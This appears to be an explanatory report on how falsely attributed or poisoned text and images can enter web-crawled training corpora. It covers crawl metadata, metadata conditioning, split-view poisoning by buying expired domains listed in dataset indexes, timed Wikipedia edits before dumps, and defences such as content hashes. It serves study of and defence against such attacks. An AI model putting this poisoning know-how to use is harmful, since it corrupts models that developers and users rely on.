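# Practical routes for planting falsely attributed text in web-crawled training corpora

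## How web text enters a training corpus and who supplies its author, date and source

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, called the training corpus, most of which comes from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so outsiders can place text where the builders of a corpus will collect it. Researchers call this data poisoning when the aim is to change what the trained model does. The known routes are expired web domains, Wikipedia edits, revived news sites, content farms (sites that publish low-grade articles in bulk) and comment sections.

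A planted text may also be falsely attributed, meaning that its recorded author, date or source is wrong. The byline may name someone who did not write it, the date may be invented, or the text may appear at the address of a publisher that never approved it. Whether a false attribution has any effect depends on the curators, who select, filter and label the documents in a corpus. They work from files that a crawler and a chain of programs produce, and different parties write different fields in those files.

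### One page, from crawl to corpus

On 15 October 2021, a crawler fetched a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée from allrecipes.co.uk. The page is now in FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from the company Hugging Face. The *FineWeb Datasheet* includes the page's finished record, which makes the steps from crawl to corpus easy to trace.

The crawler belonged to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has grown since 2007 and from which most open corpora start. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report that Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models, and 100% of those for FineWeb and DCLM, two other widely used corpora. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. The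 August crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, according to Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. About a third of the addresses were new to the archive.

Each fetched page is stored in a WARC archive file. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) reproduces a sample entry, which has two parts. The crawler writes the first, recording the address it requested, the time, the server's network address and a checksum of the response. The second is a verbatim copy of the server's reply, made up of header lines and the page's HTML. The site's operator controls all of this second part, including the date in its headers. In Merity's sample the two dates agree to the second, but only the crawler's comes from a party with no stake in the page. The operator in the sample also used a spare header line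 to advertise jobs, which shows that operators can add their own text to the headers.

The next step is text extraction, which turns HTML into plain text and drops menus and other clutter. Common Crawl offers its own plain text, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that it kept too much menu text. They instead ran the open-source extractor trafilatura on the WARC files, and models trained on the result scored better. Extraction also removes most bylines. According to its *With Python* documentation, trafilatura outputs plain text without metadata by default, so an author's name survives only if it appears in the body text.

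FineWeb's curators then dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites and kept only pages that a language classifier rated as English with a score of at least 0.65. The recipe scored 0.949. They also removed repetitive or badly formed text. To find near-copies, they compared fingerprints of each document's five-word sequences. With their settings, two documents of similarity $s$ count as duplicates with probability $1-(1-s^8)^{14}$, which is 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and nearly 99% at 0.85. They kept one randomly chosen copy from each group of duplicates.

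Most crawled documents are discarded before training. *Olmo 3* (2025) started from 252.6 billion documents in 104 Common Crawl releases. Filtering by address, length, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. After selection by topic and quality, 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final training mix, about one in eighty of the original number. Much of the discarded text was repetition, so a page that exists only once has better odds than that figure suggests. The chance that a planted text gets through crawling, extraction and filtering is its inclusion probability, which Graf and colleagues have since measured for comments.

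Three sentences of the recipe page remain, stored with an identifier, the name of the crawl, the full address, a date, the path of the archive file, the language and its score, and a count of 69 tokens. The "date" field holds the time of the crawl. No field holds the name of the recipe's writer or the day it went online.

### Index, snapshot and finished text

FineWeb's curators publish the finished text, so all its users download the same words. The contents of some other datasets can still change before users download them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on this difference.

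Some curators publish only a dataset index, a list of pairs $(url_i, c_i)$ in which $url_i$ is a web address and $c_i$ is a label such as a caption. They withhold the content itself because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. LAION-5B, for example, is an index of five billion images with captions. The curator looked at address $i$ at time $t_i$, and each user fetches its content at some later time $t_i'$. If the content has changed in between, the new content still receives the old label. An inherited label is one that a planted text receives in this way, from the page or site it sits on.

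A snapshot is a copy of a changing site, made at one time and then distributed, as happens regularly with Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Every user gets the same content, and later changes to the site do not affect it. However, the snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied, including an edit that a moderator undid ten minutes later. A corpus of finished text, such as FineWeb, contains the errors of the crawls its curators built it from, but nobody can alter it afterwards by changing a website.

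### Who supplies each field

Curators who want more than FineWeb's fields can ask the extractor for them. Trafilatura can output a page's title, author, address, host name, site name and date, among others. Suppose a curator keeps five fields for each document:

| Field | Who supplies it | Kind of metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The crawler, from the request it made | Collector-recorded |
| Site name | The site's owner, in the page's code | Page-stated |
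| Author | The site's owner; on a forum or wiki, the hosting platform, from the user's account | Page-stated or platform-assigned |
| Publication date | The site's owner; on a forum or wiki, the platform's clock | Page-stated or platform-assigned |
| Crawl date | The crawler's clock | Collector-recorded |

The extractor takes the page-stated fields from metadata that the page's owner has put in the page's code. The docs.rs documentation for *trafilatura 0.3.0*, a Rust version of the tool, lists meta tags, JSON-LD and OpenGraph, which are standard ways of describing a page. Human visitors may never see this metadata, and the extractor copies it without any means of checking whether the named author wrote any of the page.

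Writers have less control over metadata that a platform assigns. A Wikipedia record in a dataset card hosted at cnb.cool contains the article's revision number and the time of its last modification, 12:32:03 on 26 July 2023. Wikipedia's software set both, and the editor who saved that revision could not have entered a different time. An account name is weaker evidence because users of most platforms choose their own. A crawler collects a forum's timestamp as ordinary HTML, so a curator has reason to trust it only if they know the platform and know that the page came from it.

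Collector-recorded metadata is the most reliable of the three kinds, but people tend to infer too much from it. The address shows where the crawler found the text, but not who wrote it or whether the site still belongs to the people who built its reputation. Each record also has only one address, even when several people wrote on the page, so a reader's comment beneath a newspaper article enters the corpus under the newspaper's domain.

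### What curators do with the fields

Corpus builders select web pages mainly by address. *RefinedWeb*, the corpus behind the Falcon models, combined a blocklist of domains with a score computed from each page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that it also blocked common high-quality sources. *Organize the Web* (2025) gives the reason for filters of this sort, which is that curators take sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub out of the crawl so that they can add them to the mix by hand. Address-based selection can also rely on other people's judgement. WebText, the corpus of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points, as Penedo and colleagues recount.

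Pages can also be selected by author or stated date. Trafilatura's *Core functions* documentation describes one option that drops pages by listed authors and another that keeps only pages with a title, an address and a date. Both rely on the page's own metadata without checking it, so the second favours sites that fill in these fields carefully, even if the details are false.

Curators who cut a corpus by time mostly rely on crawl dates. The Common Crawl part of *Olmo 3*'s data ends on 31 December 2024 because its developers used no later crawl. A crawl date shows only the latest time a text could have been written. A page that first appears in a 2024 crawl under a byline dated 2012 may be an old page that earlier crawls missed or a new page with a false date. A single crawl can contain hundreds of millions of new addresses, so late discovery is too common to count as a warning sign.

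Dates can also determine which copy of a document survives deduplication. From each group of near-identical documents, *Olmo 3* kept the one with the most recent crawl date, while FineWeb kept one at random. Under either rule, an article that several sites have copied can enter the corpus with the address of a copy while the original publisher's record is discarded, even if nobody intended to deceive.

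Curators also decide how much of each source goes into training. *Olmo 3* trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and searched for the best one. Web pages fell from 87% of the available tokens to 76% of the training mix. Academic PDFs rose from about 10% to 13.6%, and code from 1.5% to 6.9%, which meant repeating much of the code. A text that enters through a favoured collection therefore has more weight in training than the same text on an ordinary web page.

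### Labels as part of the training text

Metadata can affect which documents a model is trained on and how often, but it can also be part of the training text. In metadata conditioning, the developer writes a label in front of each document, and the model learns to predict the document given the label. CTRL, a model from 2019, used labels taken from web addresses and the names of Reddit forums.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested the idea on ordinary web corpora. They reasoned that readers treat a joke about the Apple executive Tim Cook differently from a biography because they know where each appeared, while standard training treats both as the same sort of material. During the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document and scored the model only on predicting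 the document. They left the domain out for the last 10% so the finished model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched, on average over ten tests, a standard model trained on 240 billion.

The labels also steered the finished model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no label before the question, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. Putting Wikipedia's address first made toxic output much rarer. Invented addresses also worked. For example, factquizmaster.com raised scores on general-knowledge questions. Yet the gain in efficiency remained when Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes during training, and they concluded that the label mainly serves to group documents by source. If so, the model associates each label with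 whatever the documents under it have in common.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, set out the difference between a label that a model receives and one that it has to guess. Let $f$ be the source, say Wikipedia or Reddit, $h$ the text so far and $w$ the next token. A standard model in effect computes

$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_f P(f \mid h)\, P(w \mid f, h).$$

The first factor in the sum is the model's estimate of the source, which whoever writes the preceding text can shift with a few Reddit-like sentences. When the developer supplies $f$ directly, that factor drops out and the model relies on the label. This protects against misleading prompts, but it also makes a wrong label in training more harmful, because the model no longer has to weigh the label against the style of the text.

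If a share $\varepsilon_f$ of the documents under label $f$ is planted, a model that fits its data well learns the mixture $(1-\varepsilon_f)\,p(x \mid f) + \varepsilon_f\,q(x)$, where $p(x \mid f)$ is the distribution of the genuine text under that label and $q$ is the distribution of the planted text. The effect therefore depends on the planted share within the label. A hundred planted documents are a negligible share of a corpus of ten billion, but they make up half of everything under the name of an author with a hundred genuine articles. How closely a real model follows this formula has to be tested, and models generalise across labels in ways the formula leaves out.

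Later work tested which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared full addresses with quality scores and topic labels, and found that only the addresses sped up training. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that fine-grained quality scores help as much as addresses. With either, a model needed 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that otherwise took 100 billion. Coarse scores did not help. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that training with labels can also worsen results on some measures, and traced this to a weaker ability to infer a text's hidden properties from a short context.

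Developers have nonetheless used the method to train large released models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time and was trained with content type, language, domain and source placed before each document. *MAPLE* (2026) applied the technique to news, labelling each article with its web address, country and continent. Its corpus also includes the year of publication, but the training labels omit it. Castillo and colleagues instead computed their labels from the text, using features found in another model's internal activity. A page's owner cannot falsify such a label without changing the text, but the label also cannot identify the text's author.

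### Asking a predictor for a source or a date

One proposal from AI safety research relies on labels far more than any of this does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what its developers' data collection would turn up. A user could then ask for useful text by describing the circumstances in which it would appear. The paper's running example is research on making AI safe. GPT-3.5 was asked to continue a paper that promised a full solution, and it wrote that no single solution exists. It produced something that at least looked like an attempt when the name of a research organisation, ARC, was added to the title.

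Naming an author or a date in a prompt does not reliably specify either, since anyone can type "New York Times" or "2050" into a document. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested marking all training text with its date and web address. A user could then request an article from a reliable site at a chosen date, including a future one, with less risk that the model would predict a parody or a present-day text with a false future date. They wanted the predicted author to be human, because a model that attributes unusually good research to an AI system might predict what a hostile AI would write. In one sample, GPT-3.5 had ended an article on the future of AI by crediting it to "an AI writer".

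How well the scheme works depends on how much the model relies on the labels. Hubinger and colleagues point out that metadata is just an observation, which somebody could have faked or mislabelled. They propose that developers commit in advance, as visibly as possible, to using only genuine metadata in training. They argue that false labels in later prompts would do no harm as long as none occurs in training. A developer can keep this commitment for labels it writes itself, but for a byline or date copied from somebody else's page, keeping it depends on what outsiders can put there.

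### What earlier poisoning research assumed

In early 2023 there was little research on how an attacker could get altered examples into a web-scale training set. Hundreds of papers on data poisoning existed, but Carlini and colleagues observed that most of them assumed the attacker could already modify the training data. Those papers examined how much damage the changes would do, whether they could escape notice, how to defend against them and how to defeat the defences. For certain attacks on uncurated data, altering 0.001% of the examples was enough. Yet Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They suggested that one reason was that nobody had worked out how an attacker could insert altered examples without guessing which parts of the web a curator would collect.

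Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker could also change labels. An earlier study by Carlini and Andreas Terzis, on models that learn from captioned images, let the attacker change both the image and its caption. In the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker could change only the image, because the caption was fixed in the index.

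## Buying expired domains listed in dataset indexes (2022–2023)

The method that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2023 works because registrars lease domain names for a limited period, and holders must keep paying to renew them. If the payments stop, on purpose or by oversight, the name goes back on sale and anyone can buy it. The new holder then controls what every web address under that name returns.

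When someone buys an expired domain, links, programs and lists that pointed to the old site point to the buyer's, and people who relied on the old owner now rely on the buyer. Security researchers call this residual trust. Attackers exploited it well before anyone applied it to training data. They bought the lapsed domains of defunct banks, and domains from which other websites were still loading JavaScript. Some used a lapsed domain to take over its e-mail addresses.

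A dataset index lists web addresses and usually stays the same for years after publication. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what an indexed address serves after the index was made, so that later users download something the curator never saw. The attacker must gain control of the domain between the curator's visit and the user's download, but does not need to know when anyone will download, because keeping the domain is enough to reach every later user. People who saved the images before the attacker bought the domain are unaffected.

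Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little money or skill who cannot alter the addresses or captions in the index. But the index is public, so a buyer can read the captions first and choose domains whose captions suit the purpose. In three of the datasets they studied, PubFig, FaceScrub and VGG Face, the label is the name of the person in the photograph, usually a celebrity. Someone who buys a domain listed in one of these datasets can replace the photograph with one of any other person, and the label will stay the same.

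### What $60 and $1,000 would have bought

The study covered ten datasets. Three were sets of faces, and most of the others were large collections of images with captions that software had extracted from web pages, including LAION-400M, COYO-700M and the three parts of LAION-5B.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. They called an expired domain buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale that August. They left out names held by squatters, who register domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

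They then ranked the buyable domains by images hosted per dollar and worked down the list until the budget ran out. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in the least exposed dataset and at least 0.61% in the most exposed. (The paper's running text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, but those figures come from an earlier version with a $10,000 budget.) For LAION-400M and COYO-700M, $60 was enough to control 0.01%, which is some 41,000 of the roughly 408 million images in LAION-400M. Earlier poisoning experiments on uncurated data had often needed to poison no more than 0.01% of the data.

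Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but a new one could be vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was released. For less than $10,000, anyone could have bought expired domains that hosted 0.15% of its images, or more than a million pictures. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the data, and some of the earliest domains had lapsed before publication.

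Dead links also increase the buyer's share of what users receive. When Carlini and colleagues tried to download PubFig, a dataset from 2010, only 35.2% of its addresses returned a valid image. A buyer who controlled 0.5% of the addresses in such a list would supply about 1.4% of the images downloaded, since $0.005/(0.005+0.352) \approx 0.014$.

### Who was still downloading

Buying a domain has an effect only if someone downloads the images afterwards. Several of the datasets were years old, and researchers might by then have been sharing saved copies. To find out whether people were still downloading the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random from those on sale. Carlini reports in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, a 2023 workshop talk, that the purchases gave the team control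 over 0.01% of each dataset. From August 2022, their server logged every request, including its time, the full URL, any headers and a hash of the sender's IP address.

About 15 million requests arrived each month. Some came from ordinary visitors and general web crawlers, so the team counted a network address as a dataset downloader only if it met two conditions within the same period. It had to fetch at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for such images. For Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of 3.3 million captioned images, 64 of 2,401 network addresses met both conditions.

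The order of the requests supported the count. The index of another dataset, Conceptual 12M, lists its images in random order, yet several dozen users in the logs worked through it from beginning to end, some within hours and others over weeks. Roughly three quarters of all traffic to the domains also carried the identification of Firefox 72, a browser version out of date since February 2020. img2dataset, a free program that downloads the images in an index, sends the same identification.

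The team counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The paper gives the logging period as six months in one place and twelve in another, so the rate across all the datasets was somewhere between 67 and 133 a month. The count is probably too low for the largest datasets, because many researchers download only a subset, such as LAION-Aesthetics, and a subset download fails the 90% rule. But the logs don't show how many of the counted downloads were used to train a model.

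Nobody received a poisoned image, because the server answered every image request with the standard "not found" error. Downloaders would also have received nothing if the domains had stayed unregistered. The home page of each domain explained the study and offered to return the name to its former owner. No one had written to the contact address by the time the paper came out.

### Looking for earlier attacks

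For years, anyone could have bought the expired domains and replaced their images, so Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that somebody had. They looked for domains whose images and ownership had both changed since the dataset's release.

The researchers had the original CC3M image files for comparison. Among domains hosting more than ten of the dataset's images, one fitted the pattern. It belonged to a squatter whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded CC3M after the squatter bought the domain received advertisements paired with captions written for other pictures, although the squatter probably had no interest in training data. A stricter comparison that counted any change to a file found two more domains, but their owners had only let the directory record lapse and re-encoded their images.

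LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files. The team compared stored embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise what an image shows) with embeddings of the images they downloaded in April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images across 4.2 million domains had changed, or about 45% of the dataset. The team examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

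They therefore found no evidence of a real attack on either dataset. The CC3M result is fairly strong because the comparison covered every domain above a low threshold. In LAION-400M, an attacker who replaced a few hundred images on one small domain could easily have gone unnoticed among so many harmless changes. Both searches also predate the method's publication.

### Training a model on replaced images

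The earlier attack by Carlini and Terzis had worked on models trained on three million images. Carlini and colleagues used CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images, to test whether the attack would still work with fixed captions and a dataset more than a hundred times larger. CLIP turns each image and text into an embedding, and training moves the embedding of an image closer to that of its caption. To classify a picture, a user compares its embedding with those of the candidate labels and picks the closest.

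In one test, researchers tried to make a model misclassify a chosen picture, for example by labeling it "apple". They took 1,000 addresses in LAION-400M whose captions contained that word, all on domains that were for sale, and put the chosen picture at each, so the model was trained on it 1,000 times with captions about apples. They did this for ten labels, using domains that would have cost no more than $1,000 in total.

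In the other test, the researchers tried to get harmless pictures censored. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes with a filter that blocks any picture whose embedding is too close to a list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts. The researchers chose ten innocuous pictures and placed each at 1,000 addresses that LAION's index had marked as unsafe. The domains again fit within a $1,000 budget.

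The researchers made all the replacements in a private copy of the dataset and trained one model on it. The model misclassified six of the ten pictures as intended, and the filter blocked nine of the ten harmless ones.

The main text and the appendix disagree about how small a change this was. The main text puts 1,000 images at 0.00025% of the dataset and the appendix at 0.000025%. The correct figure is

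$$\frac{1{,}000}{408{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00000245 = 0.000245\%,$$

so the main text is right and the appendix is too low by a factor of ten. That is the share for a single target. Because one model was trained on all twenty targets at once, up to 20,000 images in its training data were replacements, or about 0.005%.

Ten targets per test are too few to estimate the success rates precisely. If the targets were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 31% to 83% for the misclassification test and from about 60% to 98% for the filter test. The researchers also picked only labels that appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains. Common words such as "apple" easily meet that threshold, but an attacker who wanted to attach pictures to a little-known person's name would find far fewer captions to use.

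### Content hashes and their cost

Carlini and colleagues proposed content hashes, short fingerprints computed from files, as a defence. With a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, any change to a file produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. The curator computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ when collecting it and publishes the hash in the index with the image's address and caption. A user who later downloads $x_i'$ computes $H(x_i')$ and discards the image unless the hashes match. Someone who buys the domain can then remove images from the dataset but cannot replace them.

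The check also discards a lot of harmless data, because website owners often resize, crop and re-encode their pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018 and downloaded the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original hash. A user who enforced the check would have lost 62% of the images still available.

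Some of the images were rightly rejected. In PubFig, 52.4% of the images that the team could still download had changed, and a face classifier trained on the unchanged images named the right person in only 46.8% of the changed ones. Some sites had replaced the photograph with a placeholder, and others had printed a watermark across the face. In FaceScrub, only 29.4% of the images had changed, and 88.2% of those were still recognisable.

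Checking images against a perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same when an image is resized or compressed, would keep more of the data. COYO-700M's index includes such a hash. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack, and that a defence that avoids losing much of the data would need new ideas.

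The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, and its reviewers objected that the attack works only where integrity checks are absent. Carlini and colleagues state this assumption and defend it by citing the practices of curators and users. At the time of their study, only PubFig and FaceScrub had cryptographic hashes of the images. Neither had an official download program, and only one of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset checked the hashes. For PubFig, the user also had to run that check as a separate step. One version of LAION-5B included a cryptographic hash, but it covered only the text of the address and caption, so it did not protect the image.

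The objection is stronger now than it was in 2022. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the curators of six of the datasets (CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset an option to check the hashes. Users still have to turn this option on, and they have a reason not to, since the CC3M figures show that they would lose more than half of their images to guard against an attack that nobody has yet observed.

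Governments have adopted the advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. The guidance, *AI Data Security* (2025), hosted by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), uses the term split-view poisoning and repeats the $60 and $1,000 figures without new measurements. It advises curators to publish a hash for every item and users to check it when they download the item. It also advises curators to download their own datasets again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed.

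A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the curator hashed. A picture that already had a false caption when the curator hashed it will pass every later check. The scheme also relies on an honest curator who gives everyone the same index. Carlini and colleagues suggested a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, so that outsiders could notice if different users received different versions.

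### Datasets still distributed as addresses

LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the LAION datasets, still publishes lists of links. It withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found links to suspected child abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. The new index has 5.5 billion links, each paired with a caption. LAION says in *Questions, answered* that its datasets contain no original media, and cites European and German law as allowing it to publish such lists for research. In mid-2026, its download page for the English part of the index showed 4,269 downloads in the previous month. These are downloads of the list, and the page does not show how many users then fetched the images.

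The Re-LAION-5B index holds a hash of each image file along with its address, according to Heise's news report on the release, *RE-LAION-5B*. LAION (2024) says it computed MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, two older types, in early 2023 in response to the study by Carlini and colleagues. LAION could later also compare the hashes with lists of known illegal images and remove the matching links without opening them.

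However, LAION computed the hashes some months after it assembled the dataset in 2022. If it used fresh downloads, it would have recorded the buyer's images as the originals for any domain that was sold in between. LAION also says the hashes ensure that no unknown image can enter a training set built from its links, but this is true only for users who run the check.

The newer *LAION-BVD* dataset (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this problem because its 1.3 billion video addresses, taken from Common Crawl, all point to YouTube, Vimeo or Dailymotion. Those companies are unlikely to let their domains lapse. Links still go dead, however, and Hochlehnert and colleagues succeeded in downloading only about 60% of the 130 million videos they tried. The platform and the person who uploaded the video determine what a working address returns.

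LAION also distributes parts of this collection as files, including 55 million captioned clips and 300 million captioned still frames. People who download those receive the same material that LAION processed. For the versions without media, LAION's *Dataset Versions* lists addresses and "additional metadata" but does not mention hashes, so it is unclear whether users have anything to check their downloads against.

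### Lapsed domains and text

The experiments on poisoned downloads and trained models all used images. The paper's dataset table also lists Falcon RefinedWeb, known as a text corpus, with 276 million items, but the paper does not explain what those items are. Corpora distributed as finished text, such as FineWeb, are not vulnerable to split-view poisoning.

The buyer of a lapsed domain could still get text into a future corpus through the next crawl. Carlini and colleagues describe in an appendix how Common Crawl revisits known addresses and would collect whatever a domain's new owner had put there. Every user of that archive would receive the same planted text, so a hash check would find no mismatch. The buyer could also add new pages for the crawler to find. Nobody moderates these pages, and the text would enter each later crawl for as long as the buyer kept the domain. People have since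 revived the sites of several defunct newspapers in a similar way.

Carlini and colleagues spent 84 cents searching ten years of Common Crawl's records for suitable domains, but it is less certain that the crawler will return to a domain once someone buys it. One of the domains they bought accounted for more than 90% of the crawler's recorded visits to all of them, while others that they had held since December 2020 saw little traffic in three years. Common Crawl seems to give lower priority to sites that have stopped working. The researchers' servers also returned errors, which may have further reduced the crawler's visits, and a buyer who served real pages might get more. The researchers did not test this, for ethical reasons.

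The effect of a planted page would depend on which corpus it entered. By one calculation, one megabyte of text is about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl archive. If the same megabyte passed the filters for CC-100, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, it would make up 0.0012% of the English part and 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. A single lapsed domain could therefore supply a substantial share of a model's training text in a language with little text on the web.

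Hashes don't help here because a general web crawl has no trusted original to compute them from, as IC3 notes in its guidance. IC3 and Carlini and colleagues both suggest relying on agreement between sites instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many domains at once. The rule suits widely copied pictures better than text, since an original article often appears on only one site and a curator who required several would discard much genuine writing.

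## Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot (2022–2023)

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors watch for bad changes. Carlini and colleagues found that half of all reversions (edits that undo an earlier edit) come within about five minutes. A vandal therefore has far less time than someone who buys a lapsed domain, who controls its pages for as long as they keep paying.

A false sentence that stays on Wikipedia for only five minutes can still enter a training corpus permanently. Wikipedia tells people who want its text in bulk to download a snapshot, or dump, instead of scraping the live site. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, publishes dumps on a regular schedule. If the Foundation's software copies a page while the false sentence is there, the correction appears only in the next dump, and a corpus built from the earlier one keeps the false sentence.

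In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation made a dump of English Wikipedia twice a month, on the 1st and the 20th. An edit made at a random time and undone five minutes later had roughly a 1 in 4,400 chance of being on the page when the dump software copied it. An attacker who knows when the software will copy a page has much better odds. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits the page shortly before then, so the dump keeps the change even if an editor soon undoes it. In the paper that included their study of expired domains, Carlini and colleagues also estimated how often this would work.

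### How predictable the copying was

Copying English Wikipedia took nearly a day, so the date of a dump alone did not determine whether it included a given edit. An edit to one article could miss the dump while a later edit to another article was included.

The process was very regular, however. The Foundation's live progress reports showed when each dump had started. Several programs then worked in parallel, each processing its share of the articles in order of ID number, at nearly the same pace from one dump to the next. The researchers could therefore use public data from one dump to predict when the software would reach a given article in the next.

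Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions of when an article would be copied fell within about 30 minutes of the copying time they later estimated. They had to estimate that time because a dump does not record when the software copied each article, and their estimate was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Adding the two errors, they concluded that an attacker could predict the true time to within an hour on average.

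### How long bad edits last

The researchers used Wikipedia's public edit history to measure the speed of moderation, because they considered the most direct method, planting bad edits and waiting for their removal, unethical. They searched the editors' comments on every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for phrases that usually mark a reversion. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. If the bad edit was really an older one, this method underestimates how long it lasted.

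About 35% of reversions took more than half an hour, and about 32% took more than an hour. The figures are close because editors catch most vandalism almost at once or miss it for a long time. Roughly nine in ten bad edits that lasted half an hour also lasted an hour, so the attack can still work if a prediction is off by half an hour.

### Too early or too late

A planted edit misses the snapshot if the software has already copied the article, but if the edit is made too early, an editor may undo it before the article is copied. An attacker who is unsure of the copying time can reduce one risk only by increasing the other.

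To estimate the overall success rate, Carlini and colleagues imagined one malicious edit to each of the $N$ articles in the encyclopedia and calculated the share that would reach the dump:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,(1-r_i).$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ comes before the copying and 0 if it comes after, and $r_i$ is the probability that an editor undoes the edit before the copying. The best balance between the risk of editing too late and the risk of having the edit undone gave 6.5%.

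The calculation is deliberately cautious. The researchers knew only an interval in which the software must have copied each article, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the interval began and survived until it ended. Some edits that would have succeeded therefore count as failures, which helps explain why the result is so far below 32%. The calculation also allows only one attempt per article, whereas somebody interested in a particular article could restore the edit each time an editor removed it.

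In other respects the estimate favours the attacker. The researchers found the best compromise with hindsight, although they thought an attacker could come close to it by studying more past dumps. They also left out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive users. Those would matter a great deal, because altering 6.5% of the encyclopedia would require trying to edit every article, with millions of edits in about a day. Carlini and colleagues do not expect anyone to poison Wikipedia on that scale. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the dump, about one in fifteen.

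The team made no edits to Wikipedia and only downloaded its official data. The 6.5% is calculated from edit records and covers only whether altered text would get into the dump, not whether a curator's filters would keep the altered article or whether a model would learn anything from it. Carlini and colleagues had looked for earlier attacks using expired domains, but they do not report searching old dumps for earlier attacks on Wikipedia. Such a search would be hard to interpret, since some ordinary vandalism must end up in every dump by chance.

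### Wikipedias in other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset of Wikipedia text that developers often use to train multilingual models. Twenty-two were easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The researchers attribute the higher estimates for smaller Wikipedias mainly to more predictable dumps rather than slower moderation. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, which leaves less room for error in predicting when the software will reach a given page. It also changes less between dumps, which keeps the pace of copying steadier. The estimates for some larger editions, including Spanish and Italian, were close to the English one.

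A language with a low estimate may still be vulnerable. Where people seldom edit, the records give a less precise copying time, so the cautious method counts many more edits as failures. Carlini and colleagues attribute the very low figures for some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, to this. They also used a list of phrases in each language to identify reversions, which found only some reversions, often those made by automated tools. If people take longer than the tools to revert bad edits, those edits last longer than the data indicate.

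The consequences are also greater outside English, because multilingual corpora tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Google trained multilingual BERT, a language model it released in 2018, entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

### Copying in random order

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes, one of which is for the Foundation to copy the articles in random order. An attacker would then not know when a given article would be copied, and would have to keep the edit in place for the whole run to be sure of success.

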